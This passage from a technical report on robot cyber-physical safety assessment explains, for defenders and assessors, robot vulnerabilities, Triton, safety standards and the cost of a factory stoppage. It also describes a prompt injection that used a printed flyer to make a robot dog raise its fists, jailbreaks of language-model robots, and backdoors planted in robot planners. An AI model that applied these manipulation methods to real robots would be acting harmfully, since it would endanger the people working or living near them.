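Laflamme had earlier studied Unitree's four-legged Go2 with a fellow researcher. They bought the robot themselves and found a serious flaw two days after it arrived on 24 October 2025 (Laflamme, 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*). The robot's internal messaging system accepted programs from anyone on its network and ran them with full privileges. Newer firmware hid the relevant messages on ordinary models, but that same week the pair found another way to reach the same code, by altering the ready-made action programs stored in the owner's phone app.

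In both demonstrations, the attacker's program ran when somebody pressed a button on the robot's handheld controller. An operator doing a normal job may therefore carry out the last step of the attack. Training staff to watch for strangers near the robot would not help at that point, and a log of button presses would contain only legitimate ones.

Unitree told the researchers that it had addressed the phone-app flaw in version 1.1.13, released in February 2026. It will probably leave the messaging flaw in the EDU models. Laflamme attributes this to the nature and requirements of that product. People buy an EDU robot to program it, presumably through much the same messages an attacker would send. A university that owns one has to block the attacker's path somewhere else, such as by keeping the robot on a network that only the laboratory's own computers can join.

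Armed forces and security teams use another four-legged robot, the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics. An INCIBE advisory, which Modern Robotics & A.I. describes, lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app and says that no solution has been reported. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and send it commands, including the emergency stop. A modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the same network could also cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back control.

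The attacker's ability to lock out the operator deserves more attention than the ability to steer the robot. Many sites' written plan for a misbehaving robot is to have the operator take over by hand. On a Vision 60 with this flaw, the attacker who caused the problem may also be able to block that takeover. Until a fix is available, the only step in the attack that the site itself controls is access to the robot's Wi-Fi, so it needs to know how that network is protected and who can join it.

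### Flaws found with an AI tool

Finding such weaknesses used to take a specialist with plenty of time. In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tested three consumer robots with CAI, an AI agent for security testing. They gave the agent only the name of each product. The agent looked for the robot's network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. A human operator guided the work and stepped in when tests reached a manufacturer's cloud systems. The tests revealed 38 flaws: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk, and 17 in a HOBOT window-cleaning robot.

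The evidence for those flaws varies in strength. On the mower, the agent gained full control of the robot's computer, found login details shared by the whole fleet, and confirmed that it could send commands to any of the 267 mowers then connected. On the window cleaner, it tried 16 commands that worked without a login, some of which controlled the motors. The study's claim that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot clings to a window is an inference. Two of the exoskeleton's twelve flaws come from reading the app's code, with no working attack. The most worrying possibility, an arithmetic error that might reverse a motor setting while someone is wearing the device, is unconfirmed.

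The study gives a range of up to 70 metres for the window cleaner, a figure taken from the data sheet of its radio module. IOActive (2026), a security firm that employs one of the study's co-authors, instead writes that the exoskeleton accepts motor commands from that distance. The figure describes a different machine, so it shouldn't be used to decide how far to keep strangers from a person in an exoskeleton.

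Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that the agent was three to five times as fast as experts across the three robots, based on approximate times that they do not present as controlled measurements. An independent human team tested the same exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. These comparisons show a smaller gain than the paper's claim that AI has cut months of specialised research to hours. The people who tested CAI also develop it. The results suggest that CAI saves a skilled tester a good part of a day on a product with almost no protection.

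That is still a significant change, because products with almost no protection are common. All three robots lacked basic login checks somewhere, and IOActive says it found unauthenticated services and unsigned updates in robots in 2017. AI tools can also find subtler mistakes. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given code but no hints, found 11 of 21 known logic errors, where software does the wrong thing without crashing. Unitree's missing ownership check was this kind of error. An assessor who rates a link as difficult because it requires rare expertise should probably revisit that rating every few months.

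### What a count of published flaws can say

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software they run on. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main figures, from data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe weaknesses that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe ones that require someone to touch the hardware.

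For the 255 records specific to robots, the figures are:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs only a network connection, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The group judges that the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

The first row counts disclosed flaws, which are not a sample of the robots in use, so it does not show that strangers could attack two thirds of robots. Suppose a site has 90 robot arms with no published flaws and 10 humanoids with eight, all of which an attacker can use over the network. Every record for that site would describe a network attack, but the records would concern only a tenth of its robots. The arms might have no published flaws because they are well built, or because nobody has examined them.

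Which robots get examined depends on a few people and what they can afford. Laflamme worked on both the Go2 and the G1 and contributed to the study with the AI agent, while Makris was involved in both UniPwn and the Yarbo mower. Unitree has many entries partly because its robots are cheap enough for two researchers to buy one together. Unitree also pays for reports. A large welding arm is expensive, needs a three-phase supply and is too big for a flat.

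The group that compiled the figures also has its own interests. The hacking-contest listing site CTFtime names researchers from VicOne, which sells robot security, as the organisers of the community's conference event. That is a reason to check individual records before relying on the totals, though it does not make the counts wrong, and the group stresses that the safety column is its own analysis and does not represent proven attacks.

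If there is no evidence of a fix, there may be no fix, or there may be one that nobody has checked, as with the G1's September firmware. The comparable figure for AI software is 90%, so robots seem to lag, though some of the gap may come from how openly software projects publish their repairs. Even a confirmed fix protects a robot only once someone installs it.

The totals also omit the number most useful to an assessor, which is how many flaws a stranger can reach and use to affect physical safety. A dangerous path needs a flaw that meets both conditions. Of the 255 records, 167 describe flaws open to a stranger on the network and 81 describe flaws related to safety. Because the two groups add up to only 248, they might not overlap at all, or all 81 safety-related flaws might be open to a stranger. The best use of the database is to check the individual records for a particular model, which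 can show whether it has a flaw of both kinds. A site that finds its own robot there has a documented link to test.

### Entry through what the robot sees or is told

Some attackers need no access to the robot's software. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, VicOne showed a robot dog that ran on a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words directly into movements. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes how the dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart sign when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then held a printed flyer in front of the smiling woman. The flyer contained ordinary text along with phrases about combat stance and hostility in large bold type. The dog read the flyer and raised its fists.

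This kind of manipulation is called prompt injection. The model receives the picture and the words through the same camera, and it cannot reliably distinguish text that describes the world from text meant as an order. In the chain of modules, the attacker changes the surroundings, s, and the planner treats part of the observation as if it were the instruction, u.

The demonstration used a physical robot in front of an audience, which is better evidence than a simulated test. However, the setup rather favoured the attacker, because VicOne had trained the model itself and the fighting pose was one of the responses it had taught the dog. The flyer made the dog choose the wrong response, and the dog hit nobody. If a hospital cart's planner can only pick a ward and a route, the equivalent would be a delivery to the wrong ward, which may be serious if the cart is carrying blood.

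Limiting the movements a robot's planner can request protects the robot only if injected instructions cannot affect anything outside the planner. In a 2025 talk listed by CCC, the German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that they had injected instructions into the AI agent on Unitree robots and gained complete control of the computer it ran on. An attacker with that control, which UniBLEed also gave, is no longer limited to the movements the model can request. A site should therefore find out which programs and files the robot's language model can reach, as well as which movements it can request.

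RoboPAIR, by Robey and colleagues, was an early jailbreak of robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree Go2 and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model complies despite its safety training. Gong and colleagues cite RoboPAIR for showing that people could talk such robots into harmful behaviour. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which spoken conversation led robot agents to unsafe actions. Both studies show that an attacker's words can lead to harmful robot behaviour, but neither gives a success rate that an assessor could apply to a robot with a newer model.

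A filter for hostile language would catch only some of these attacks. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, because checking the text doesn't establish whether the movement is safe in that place. For example, "Take the shortest route" is harmless on an empty floor at night but may send a loaded cart through a crowded waiting room at visiting time.

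An attacker may also tamper with the model before the robot's owner receives it. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is a change made during training that lets a model behave normally until a chosen word or object appears. Gong and colleagues give the example of BadVLA, which plants a backdoor in a vision-language-action model. At IROS 2026, a robotics conference, researchers presented MuTRAP, which plants a backdoor in a language-model planner, and PROTEA, a defence against it.

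Ordinary acceptance tests are very unlikely to reveal a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a word that hospital staff never use, the cart could plan 10,000 normal orders correctly without the trigger ever being tested. The evidence for this link has to come from the model's history: who trained it, who could alter it afterwards, and whether the copy on the robot is identical to the one the manufacturer approved.

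Another option is to check each finished plan. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, because the checker only has to detect steps that don't belong, such as opening the medicine drawer during a linen delivery. But it will miss a harmful plan in which every step looks normal. A delivery to ward 6 instead of ward 4 would be a valid plan for a different order, so the checker would have to compare the plan with the nurse's request.

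### From a simulator to a corridor

Researchers often test attacks on AI models in simulation or on stored images because it's cheaper and nobody gets hurt, but it's hard to tell from the results how an attack would affect a physical robot. Gong and colleagues grade how well an attack works under the conditions of its original test. A high grade from a simulator therefore applies only to the simulated conditions, and comparing it with a lower grade from a real robot could be misleading.

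The chain of modules shows which part of an attack's path a simulated test provides evidence for. If an attack makes a planner in a simulator produce a harmful plan, that is good evidence that the attack can change p. The robot still has to turn the plan into an action and the action into motor commands. Its motion controller might reject a movement that its joints cannot perform, or a separate safety system might stop the robot. A test that only produces text does not cover any of these later steps.

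Simulation can overstate the danger in other ways. A printed sign that fools a model in a clean image may fail in a corridor where the light is poor and the robot sees it at an angle for half a second. Suppose the model misreads the sign in 30% of single images, and the cart must make the same mistake in five successive images before it reaches a person. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 90% per image, it would be 59%. But successive images of one sign are similar, so the mistakes will tend to occur together and the true figures could be much higher.

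Scoring decisions one at a time can also underestimate the harm, because it leaves out momentum. Feng and colleagues note that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. A loaded cart that makes a wrong decision for one second needs further time and distance to stop. Feng and colleagues recommend closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the robot senses next. In such a test, the cart might turn towards the sign, lose sight of it and recover, or it might turn and face a staircase.

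A site that depends on a robot with such a model can run a small closed-loop test itself. The test uses the actual robot, at reduced speed in a closed corridor, with a dummy in place of the visitor and a few signs and spoken orders that conflict with the cart's task. A dozen runs can't establish a low failure rate, but if the cart obeys a sign even once, the hospital has direct evidence for a link it had only assumed. A clean result applies only to the model version tested, so the hospital should record that version and repeat the test when an update replaces it.

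## Checking that safety functions survive an attack

Even if an intruder reaches the hospital cart's main computer, the cart's separate safety controller should still cut power to the wheels when a person is in the way. An assessor can check this with a hostile-computer test. The assessor assumes that an attacker already controls the main computer, the fleet manager and every network they can reach, and then asks which safety functions still work.

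The assumption is harsh but realistic, since researchers have taken full control of the computers in a Unitree G1, a Go2 and a Hookii lawnmower. It also keeps the results valid for longer, because an emergency stop that works while an attacker controls the computer will work however the attacker got in.

For each safety function, the assessor looks at what it senses, what makes the decision, what it switches off, and who can change its settings or reset it. The table lists these details for three of the cart's functions.

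| Safety function | What a hostile computer could try | The function survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Restart the motors after someone has pressed the button | The button cuts motor power through its own wiring, and only a person at the cart can reset it |
| Stop for an obstacle | Alter the safety controller's program or the scanner's settings | The main computer cannot write to either |
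| Speed limit near people | Report a false speed or a false location | The safety controller measures the speed itself and does not rely on the main computer for the location |

The speed limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose the safety controller allows 1.5 m/s in storage corridors and 0.3 m/s on wards, and relies on the main computer for the cart's location. An attacker who controls the main computer could report a storage corridor while the cart is on a ward, and the controller, though working correctly, would allow 1.5 m/s there.

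In the physical part of the test, a tester makes the main computer drive the cart at a dummy in a closed area and ignore every obstacle. A colleague presses the emergency stop and checks that the computer cannot restart the motors. This only shows how the safety controller's present program behaves, so the tester also has to find out whether the main computer could later replace that program.

### Separate hardware with a way in

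The MiR robot had the separate hardware that safety engineers ask for, but it fails the test because an intruder could write to the safety controller through the robot's own network. In the laboratory demonstration described in *Case study*, Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (2019) could read the safety program out of the controller, change it and load it back. According to Zhu and colleagues, a simple change was enough to make the scanners' signals useless.

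Mobile Industrial Robots calls the default password especially critical when combined with a second flaw, which could let an attacker join the robot's internal network over its Wi-Fi. The company lists every software version as affected. The password belongs to the safety controller, so updating the robot's other software does not change it. Newer robots come with a unique password on a printed sheet, but anyone who has seen the sheet could still get in the same way. It would be safer to leave the programming port disconnected during normal work, so that a technician has to open the cover and plug in a cable to use it.

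A separate safety controller can also depend on shared sensors. The MiR's scanners serve both navigation and safety, and an attacker may also alter their configuration, according to the public description of the vulnerability reproduced by the security company Rapid7. If a scanner no longer reports objects in part of its view, the safety controller will let the cart drive into them, even though the controller's program is intact. An assessor therefore has to compare both the program and the scanner's settings with the approved versions.

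Robot arms have had similar problems. According to SecurityWeek, Cerrudo and Apa of IOActive combined six vulnerabilities to remotely change the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm and disable its emergency functions. These arms share a workspace with people, often without a fence, so people's safety depends largely on those settings. This was also a research demonstration, not an attack on a factory.

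An emergency stop with a working button can still fail if someone can reset it remotely. Andreas Makris, who drove a Yarbo lawnmower remotely, said that a remote operator could release the mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop. If he is right, the stop fails the hostile-computer test, because a person under the mower cannot rely on it to stay still. A local emergency stop should hold until someone standing at the machine resets it, and a network message should not be able to release it.

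### Triton

Attackers have also targeted a safety system in a working plant. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Triton targets Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The plant was not a robot site, but its safety system had the same job as the cart's safety controller, which is to act when the ordinary controls have failed.

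The security company Symantec reported that the malware reached the safety system through a Windows computer connected to it. The attackers then used a previously unreported flaw to install a backdoor in the controllers. Physical keys on the controllers could have kept the attackers out, but staff had left several in a position that allowed access.

In June 2017 the intruders set off the safety system and the plant shut down for a time. Staff mistook this for a mechanical problem. A second shutdown in August led to the investigation that uncovered the malware. Nobody was hurt. In 2018 FireEye, another security company, concluded that the malware most likely came from a Russian state research institute, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2020.

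Accounts differ on how close the plant came to disaster. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes what appears to be the same case. It says the attackers had programmed a sequence to destroy the plant, which stopped because they made a mistake. Others say only that the malware could have disabled the safety system. Either way, the attackers had become able to remove the plant's protection, and they were discovered because the system shut down when they disturbed it.

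A physical key is a good barrier because no software can turn it. But it works only if somebody turns it back and removes it after maintenance, so an assessor should look at the key on an ordinary working day rather than read about it in the manual. The two months between the shutdowns also suggest that, after an unexplained safety stop, staff at robot sites should take the simple precaution of comparing the safety controller's program with the approved copy before they restart the robot.

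### Filters that change the movement

The cart's safety controller can respond only by stopping the cart. A humanoid with such a controller would stop too often at a crowded table, where something is nearly always close to an arm. Some robots therefore use a safety filter, software that alters a planned motion when it would break a safety rule. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Not an Accident* that such filters have reached pilot use in large industries.

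Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the command closest to the planned one that still respects a limit on how the robot's safety may change:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to φ̇(x, u) ≤ ρ(φ(x)) and u ∈ U

Here u_ref is the planned command, x is the state of the robot and U is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The safety index φ is positive when the robot is too close to something and zero or negative otherwise. φ̇ is its rate of change, and ρ sets the highest rate allowed. The full version gives some joints more weight than others and has one such limit for each safety rule.

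Suppose a cart must keep at least half a metre from a wall. Its index can be φ = 0.5 − d, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. One common type of filter, the control barrier function, uses the limit ρ = −λφ. If λ is 1 per second and the cart is 1.5 m away, φ is −1 and the cart may approach at up to 1 m/s, so the filter leaves a planned speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged. At 0.7 m from the wall, φ is −0.2, and the filter reduces the planned speed to 0.2 m/s. If the cart can change speed instantly, it slows smoothly and never crosses the half-metre line.

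Real machines have momentum, so their filters must account for speed as well as distance. In a simplified case, the filter requires a fixed rate of braking. An arm moving at 1 m/s with 20 cm of clearance must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more (v²/2d) to avoid a collision. If the filter requires only 2 m/s², the arm can slow exactly as required and still hit the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. If the filter requires 4 m/s² but the motors can deliver only 3 m/s², no command satisfies the limit. The setting therefore has to be between 2.5 and 3 m/s², and a different speed or posture would change that range.

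A safety filter fails the hostile-computer test if it runs on the main computer, because an intruder on that computer can switch the filter off. Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do to a G1 included disabling collision detection. An assessor should therefore count a filter as protection against an intruder only if it runs on a computer that the main one cannot alter and sends its commands to the motors by a route that the main computer cannot bypass.

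### A normal request that ends in a collision

Even a well-protected filter may fail without any intrusion. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues published SIREN, a tool that searches for ordinary requests that lead a humanoid into a position its filter cannot get it out of. The attacker is a user of the robot, such as a hospital visitor who asks it to fetch a glass of water while it is delivering medicine. The robot can carry out either task safely by itself, but a collision happens when it returns to the original task from the posture in which the request left it.

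In one simulated case, the robot had to move its right hand from below an obstacle to a point on its left. The attack added a target to the right of the obstacle, which made the arm come back too fast. The filter detected the obstacle and commanded the arm away from it, but the arm could not turn in time. The attack failed when the researchers made the filter require a faster escape, but worked again when they raised the requirement further. During the movement, the part of the arm nearest to the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, and the robot could then no longer meet the requirement.

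Bao and colleagues tested seven filters and found at least one working attack on each in simulation. They then reproduced one randomly chosen attack per filter on a physical Unitree G1, using only the upper body and a single fixed obstacle. The same kind of failure occurred with all seven. This is strong evidence that the problem exists outside the simulator, although one scenario per filter cannot show how often it would occur.

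A second experiment measured how easily a search could find such requests. SIREN found 3,277 attacks (65.5% of trials) and a random search found 1,760 (35.2%). SIREN therefore found 1.86 times as many, well short of the threefold gain reported in the paper's abstract. The text gives 35 scenarios, but the results list 40, and the percentages fit 40 scenarios with 125 trials each. The search's score ranks a collision above a timeout, but both appear to count as attacks, so 3,277 is not the number of collisions.

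The random search is the more worrying result because it found an attack in every scenario, and about one in three arbitrary extra targets made the robot fail. A visitor who innocently asks for a glass of water could presumably cause the same failure. However, the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they already knew an attack existed, and they say they cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. Some scenarios also left the robot very little clearance. In the first experiment, if the published units are right, the original movements cleared the obstacle by less than 3 mm even without an attack. A site that keeps its robots further from obstacles may have far fewer dangerous postures.

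Bao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the filter and its settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's current task. Someone could learn the filter and its settings by buying the same model of robot, and the rest by standing in the room. A search took about an hour on average, so an attacker would have to prepare for a task that the robot repeats. The tests also left out the robot's errors in locating itself and the objects around it, which might spoil an attack or make one easier.

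The simplest defence is for the robot to refuse new requests while a task is running, or at least to finish the current task first. Bao and colleagues recommend this, though they accept that it makes the robot less flexible. Attackers would find it much harder to time a request, but the filter would still check only the present moment and could still steer the robot into a corner. A filter that checked whether the robot would have a way out a few seconds later would address the cause, but no one yet knows how to guarantee this for a humanoid in an arbitrary room.

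### How much protection each safety function needs

An assessor can use the hostile-computer test to find which functions an attacker could disable, but a manufacturer also needs to decide how strong the protection should be. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, gives a method for doing so and is meant to support the EU's Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that a final draft was in its last vote in early October 2026. "Corruption" here means any accidental or deliberate change to software, data or signals that could make a machine dangerous.

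Under the standard, each safety function has a safety-related security level (SRSL). The descriptions in the table follow Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*.

| Level | Situation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The function is isolated, or corrupting it would not affect safety | No specific security measures |
| 1 | Accidents and low-effort interference | Basic integrity checks and controlled access |
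| 2 | Deliberate manipulation of a connected machine by a moderately capable attacker | Authenticated access, protected messages and data, a record of relevant changes |
| 3 | Sophisticated attackers and a highly connected machine | Several layers of defence, strong cryptography, strict access control, thorough monitoring |
| 4 | Very high exposure and critical consequences | The highest assurance and resilience |

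The training course *prEN 50742* from Pilz, a safety equipment maker, also lists levels 0 to 4. IBF Solutions describes only levels 0 to 3, so a manufacturer should check the published standard before planning for level 4.

The level depends on how severe an injury the function prevents and how easily someone could corrupt the function. Ease of corruption depends on how exposed the machine is, how long an attacker would have, and how capable the attacker is. On the hospital cart, the cable from the scanner runs under a closed cover, while anyone in the corridor may be able to reach the safety controller over Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi connection would therefore determine the level for the whole function. DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), a test checklist based on the 2025 draft, tells inspectors to use the highest attack potential among all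 the connections.

A manufacturer may not argue that nobody would bother to attack its product. CENELEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) says that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted". Under DGUV's more precise checklist, inspectors count the chance that an attempt would succeed but must ignore the chance of becoming a target. This seems right for a manufacturer, which cannot know whether its next customer will be a bakery or an arms factory. But an operator with twelve carts and a small budget has to decide which weakness to fix first, and for that it needs some idea of who might attack.

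DGUV's checklist also requires evidence that would have exposed the change to the MiR robot's safety program. The machine must automatically record changes to safety software and settings, protect the record from tampering, and keep it for at least five years. It must also be able to show, in readable form, which software version and configuration it is running. An assessor should find out where the record is stored, because if it is on the main computer, an intruder who alters the safety program may also be able to delete the entry.

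The draft has gaps that matter for robots. It covers a machine's interfaces to outside systems but not the systems themselves, the user's role, or machines installed before publication. Unitree's cloud service, which exposed the G1's encrypted key, would be out of scope. CENELEC also states in the draft that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards", meaning that an attacker can only cause hazards the ordinary risk assessment should already list. That is reasonable for a packaging machine with a few moving parts, but a humanoid can walk to many places and pick up many objects, so its list of hazards is much harder to complete. Any safety function missing from the list gets no level.

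### What authentication costs on a radio link

Security measures take time and space, which matters for a safety function that must act within a fraction of a second. Beuster and colleagues measured these effects on a laboratory version of an industrial control chain. A sensor sent readings over a short-range radio system called IO-Link Wireless to a gateway, which passed them to a controller by Ethernet cable, Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. They ran 10,000 cycles for each combination of network and security setting, in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were in use.

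Cryptography added little delay, raising the average on the sensor's radio link from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds. The extra bytes in each message were a bigger problem because they reduced the number of devices that could share a radio track. Up to eight devices could share one track when the messages had no safety data. The safety layer, which detects lost or repeated messages, reduced this to four, and adding a four-byte authentication code, which proves where a message came from, reduced it to two. A machine with 16 wireless safety sensors would therefore need two tracks without protection, four with the safety layer and eight with authentication as well. These figures apply to a 5-millisecond cycle, and a slower one might leave room for more devices.

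The next table gives the delays between the gateway and the controller, in milliseconds.

| Network | Average, no safety layer | Average, level 3 | Longest in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 1.78 | 4.12 | 9.80 |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.23 | 5.45 | 89.54 |
| Private 5G | 15.36 | 30.88 | 61.39 |

Most of the increase comes from the safety layer, which needs a request and a reply in each cycle. Moving from level 0 to level 3 added less than 4 milliseconds even on 5G. On this evidence, a manufacturer can't use delay as a reason to leave safety messages unauthenticated.

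The longest delay determines how the machine must be set up. Wireless safety functions use a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. A 70-millisecond watchdog would have tolerated every delay on 5G but would have stopped the machine at least once in each Wi-Fi test. Beuster and colleagues therefore prefer 5G and call its delays bounded, but their measurements are too limited to support that word. At the testbed's 50-millisecond application cycle, 10,000 cycles last little more than eight minutes, and the researchers have yet to test heavy traffic or many devices at once. A site should measure its own delays over several full shifts before it sets the timer.

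Authentication stops an attacker from forging an "all clear" message, but it can't ensure that a message arrives. An attacker who jams the radio will trip the watchdog and stop every machine that depends on it. Stopping a welding arm behind a fence interrupts production, but stopping some other robots can injure people.

### Choosing a safe state

According to DGUV, a 2014 attack on a German steel plant prevented staff from shutting down a blast furnace in a controlled way and caused massive damage. A blast furnace has to go through a sequence of steps to shut down safely, and the equipment that carries out those steps needs as much protection as the furnace. The same is true of any robot that must complete other actions before it can stop safely.

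People who know the work can choose a safe state by going through the task stage by stage. At each stage they ask which condition would do the least harm, how long the robot could stay in it, and what has to keep working to get it there. They then repeat the hostile-computer test on the parts that have to keep working. A safe state that depends on the main computer protects people from breakdowns elsewhere in the robot but not from an intruder.

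Before an operation, a surgical arm can safely stop and lock. Once an instrument is inside the patient, a sudden loss of power could let the arm sag, while a rigidly locked arm could injure a patient who moves. If the instrument is gripping a blood vessel, opening the grip could cause bleeding. A sensible safe state would then be to hold the position with limited force, keep the grip as it is and switch off any cutting or heating at the tip. The surgeon would also need a mechanical way to release the instrument and withdraw it by hand. A manual release and brakes that engage without power would still work if an attacker controlled the computer, and the surgical team should practise using them.

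A humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. Bao and colleagues warn that an ordinary emergency stop, or an automatic move to a fixed recovery pose, can make the robot fall or hit something. A falling G1 is heavy enough to hurt a child or a patient in a bed. The better sequence is to stop the arms, bring the feet into a stable stance, lower the body, and then cut the power. But the software that keeps the robot balanced as it lowers itself may run on the computer that the intruder controls.

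The manufacturer can put a simple "sit down" program on a separate controller with its own balance sensor and priority control of the motors. Otherwise, the site has to accept that the robot will fall when someone cuts its power, and keep people farther away than the robot can reach as it falls. In a laboratory, a frame or an overhead tether can catch it. A hospital with none of these protections should not let the robot work beside a bed, however good its safety filter is.

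The best response for a driverless car changes within a few metres. Before a junction, the car can brake and wait. If it stops in the middle of one, it is in the path of crossing traffic and may block an ambulance, as driverless cars have done in San Francisco. A car already in the junction should usually clear it at low speed and pull over where there is room. If a person is directly in front of the car, it should stop at once, wherever it is.

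This gives the car's designers a harder problem than the cart's. If a rule lets the car keep moving after a fault, an attacker who controls its computer can use that rule to keep it moving. A separate fallback controller should therefore decide whether the car continues. This controller should have its own brakes and obstacle sensors, and be able to drive only slowly and for a short distance. The car should also enter a junction only when there is space on the far side, so that the fallback controller has somewhere to drive it. If the fallback controller fails as well, the car should brake and call for help, because a blocked junction is less dangerous than an uncontrolled moving car.

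## Assessing consequences in factories and warehouses

After identifying which safety functions an attacker could disable, an assessor works out how their loss would affect the site. In a factory or warehouse, the likely losses are a stopped production line, defective products and an injured worker. One compromised robot can cause any of these, and the most visible loss is often not the most expensive.

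Much of the evidence goes back to a 2017 paper, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, in which Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took over the controller of a caged ABB arm through its network connection. They made the arm stray from a straight line by just under 2 mm. They also altered the pendant, the handheld screen an operator uses to control the arm, so that it showed the motors off and the arm in manual mode when the motors were on and the arm could run by itself.

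Finally, they prepared settings meant to drive the joints past their physical limits. They never ran these because they could not risk breaking the installation, which had cost about $75,000. A technician who normally operated the arm looked at the settings and agreed they would be destructive. The damage to the robot is therefore a well-informed inference, unlike the loss of accuracy and the false display, which they produced in the laboratory.

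ABB had already fixed most of these flaws when the results came out, and a companion paper, *Rogue Robots*, singles out the company for readily taking up the researchers' suggestions. Other makers' controllers have a similar design, but Quarta and colleagues warned against assuming that they have the same flaws. A follow-up, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, widened the study from one arm to a typical factory network.

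### A stopped line

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer or encrypts its files until the victim pays. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) describes Akerbeltz, a prototype built to attack the UR3, a small robot arm from Universal Robots. It locked the arm's controls, encrypted its programs and displayed a message on the handheld control pendant. The researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which sells protection for robots, and wanted to pressure Universal Robots to respond to their reports of flaws. They did not release the code, and at the time they knew of no robot malware in use outside the laboratory.

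Akerbeltz also disabled the arm's default safety configuration, which could prolong a stoppage. Under Universal Robots' instructions, a robot counts as a new system if anybody changes a safety parameter, so the factory has to repeat the risk assessment. A factory with good backups might reload its programs in an hour but still be unable to restart the arm that day.

A year later, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, attacked a mostly simulated assembly line with six Universal Robots arms. They had divided its network into levels, following official guidance that included parts of IEC 62443. All four groups of attacks disrupted or took over the ROS software that coordinated the robots, and three gave the team control of most of the arms. Some robots resisted the attacks, and the team had protected some of the controllers with a product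 from Alias Robotics. Two of the authors worked there, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the exercise.

A factory's robots can stop even when no one attacks them directly. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, counted 57 publicly known cyber attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ransomware gangs caused most of them, and many of their attacks affected only office computers. Robots that still work have no tasks to carry out if the system that issues orders and shipping labels is down.

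The report comes partly from Waterfall, a vendor of network security hardware, but it lists every incident in its 2025 count, including the long shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover, so readers can check the total. Ginter and colleagues consider that total an underestimate and expect it to rise again in 2026 and 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, sees a similar shift in this year's attacks on American companies. A factory should therefore test how long its robots can keep working with the office network switched off, for example on a quiet weekend.

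Figures for how long such stoppages last vary widely. Kaspersky's *OT security leaders take the helm* (2026), based on a security vendor's survey, gives an average disruption of 15.3 hours per incident. Nearly 60% of the manufacturers put the damage above $1 million per incident. Eight months earlier, Kaspersky (2025) gave the average length of a ransomware attack as 13 days, about twenty times as long.

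The two figures measure different things. The 13-day figure comes from the vendor's reports on incidents it responded to, which were probably more serious than most. An attack can also last longer than the stoppage it causes. Kaspersky also estimated that ransomware could have cost manufacturers $18 billion in the first three quarters of 2025 if the attacks its software blocked had succeeded.

SANS (2025), a security training organisation, ran a vendor-sponsored survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals. It found that 21.5% of their organisations had experienced an incident in the past year. Four in ten incidents disrupted operations, and almost one in five took over a month to put right. The survey does not report robots separately. An assessor can use it to choose a range of stoppages to plan for, such as one shift, two days and two weeks, but the cost of each has to come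 from the factory's own accounts.

### Defective products

A fault that makes products slightly defective is harder to notice than a stopped line, and it can continue until somebody measures a product. In an example with invented figures, a line makes 60 units an hour and earns a margin of 500 euros on each. If it stops for eight hours, the factory loses 480 units and 240,000 euros. Suppose instead that someone alters a robot so that it puts a weld in slightly the wrong place, and the line keeps running. If nobody notices for 24 hours, the fault affects 1,440 units. Inspecting and repairing them at 400 euros each costs 576,000 euros.

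| Event | Duration | Units | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line stopped | 8 hours | 480 not made | €240,000 |
| Fault unnoticed | 2 hours | 120 to repair | €48,000 |
| Fault unnoticed | 10 hours | 600 to repair | €240,000 |
| Fault unnoticed | 24 hours | 1,440 to repair | €576,000 |
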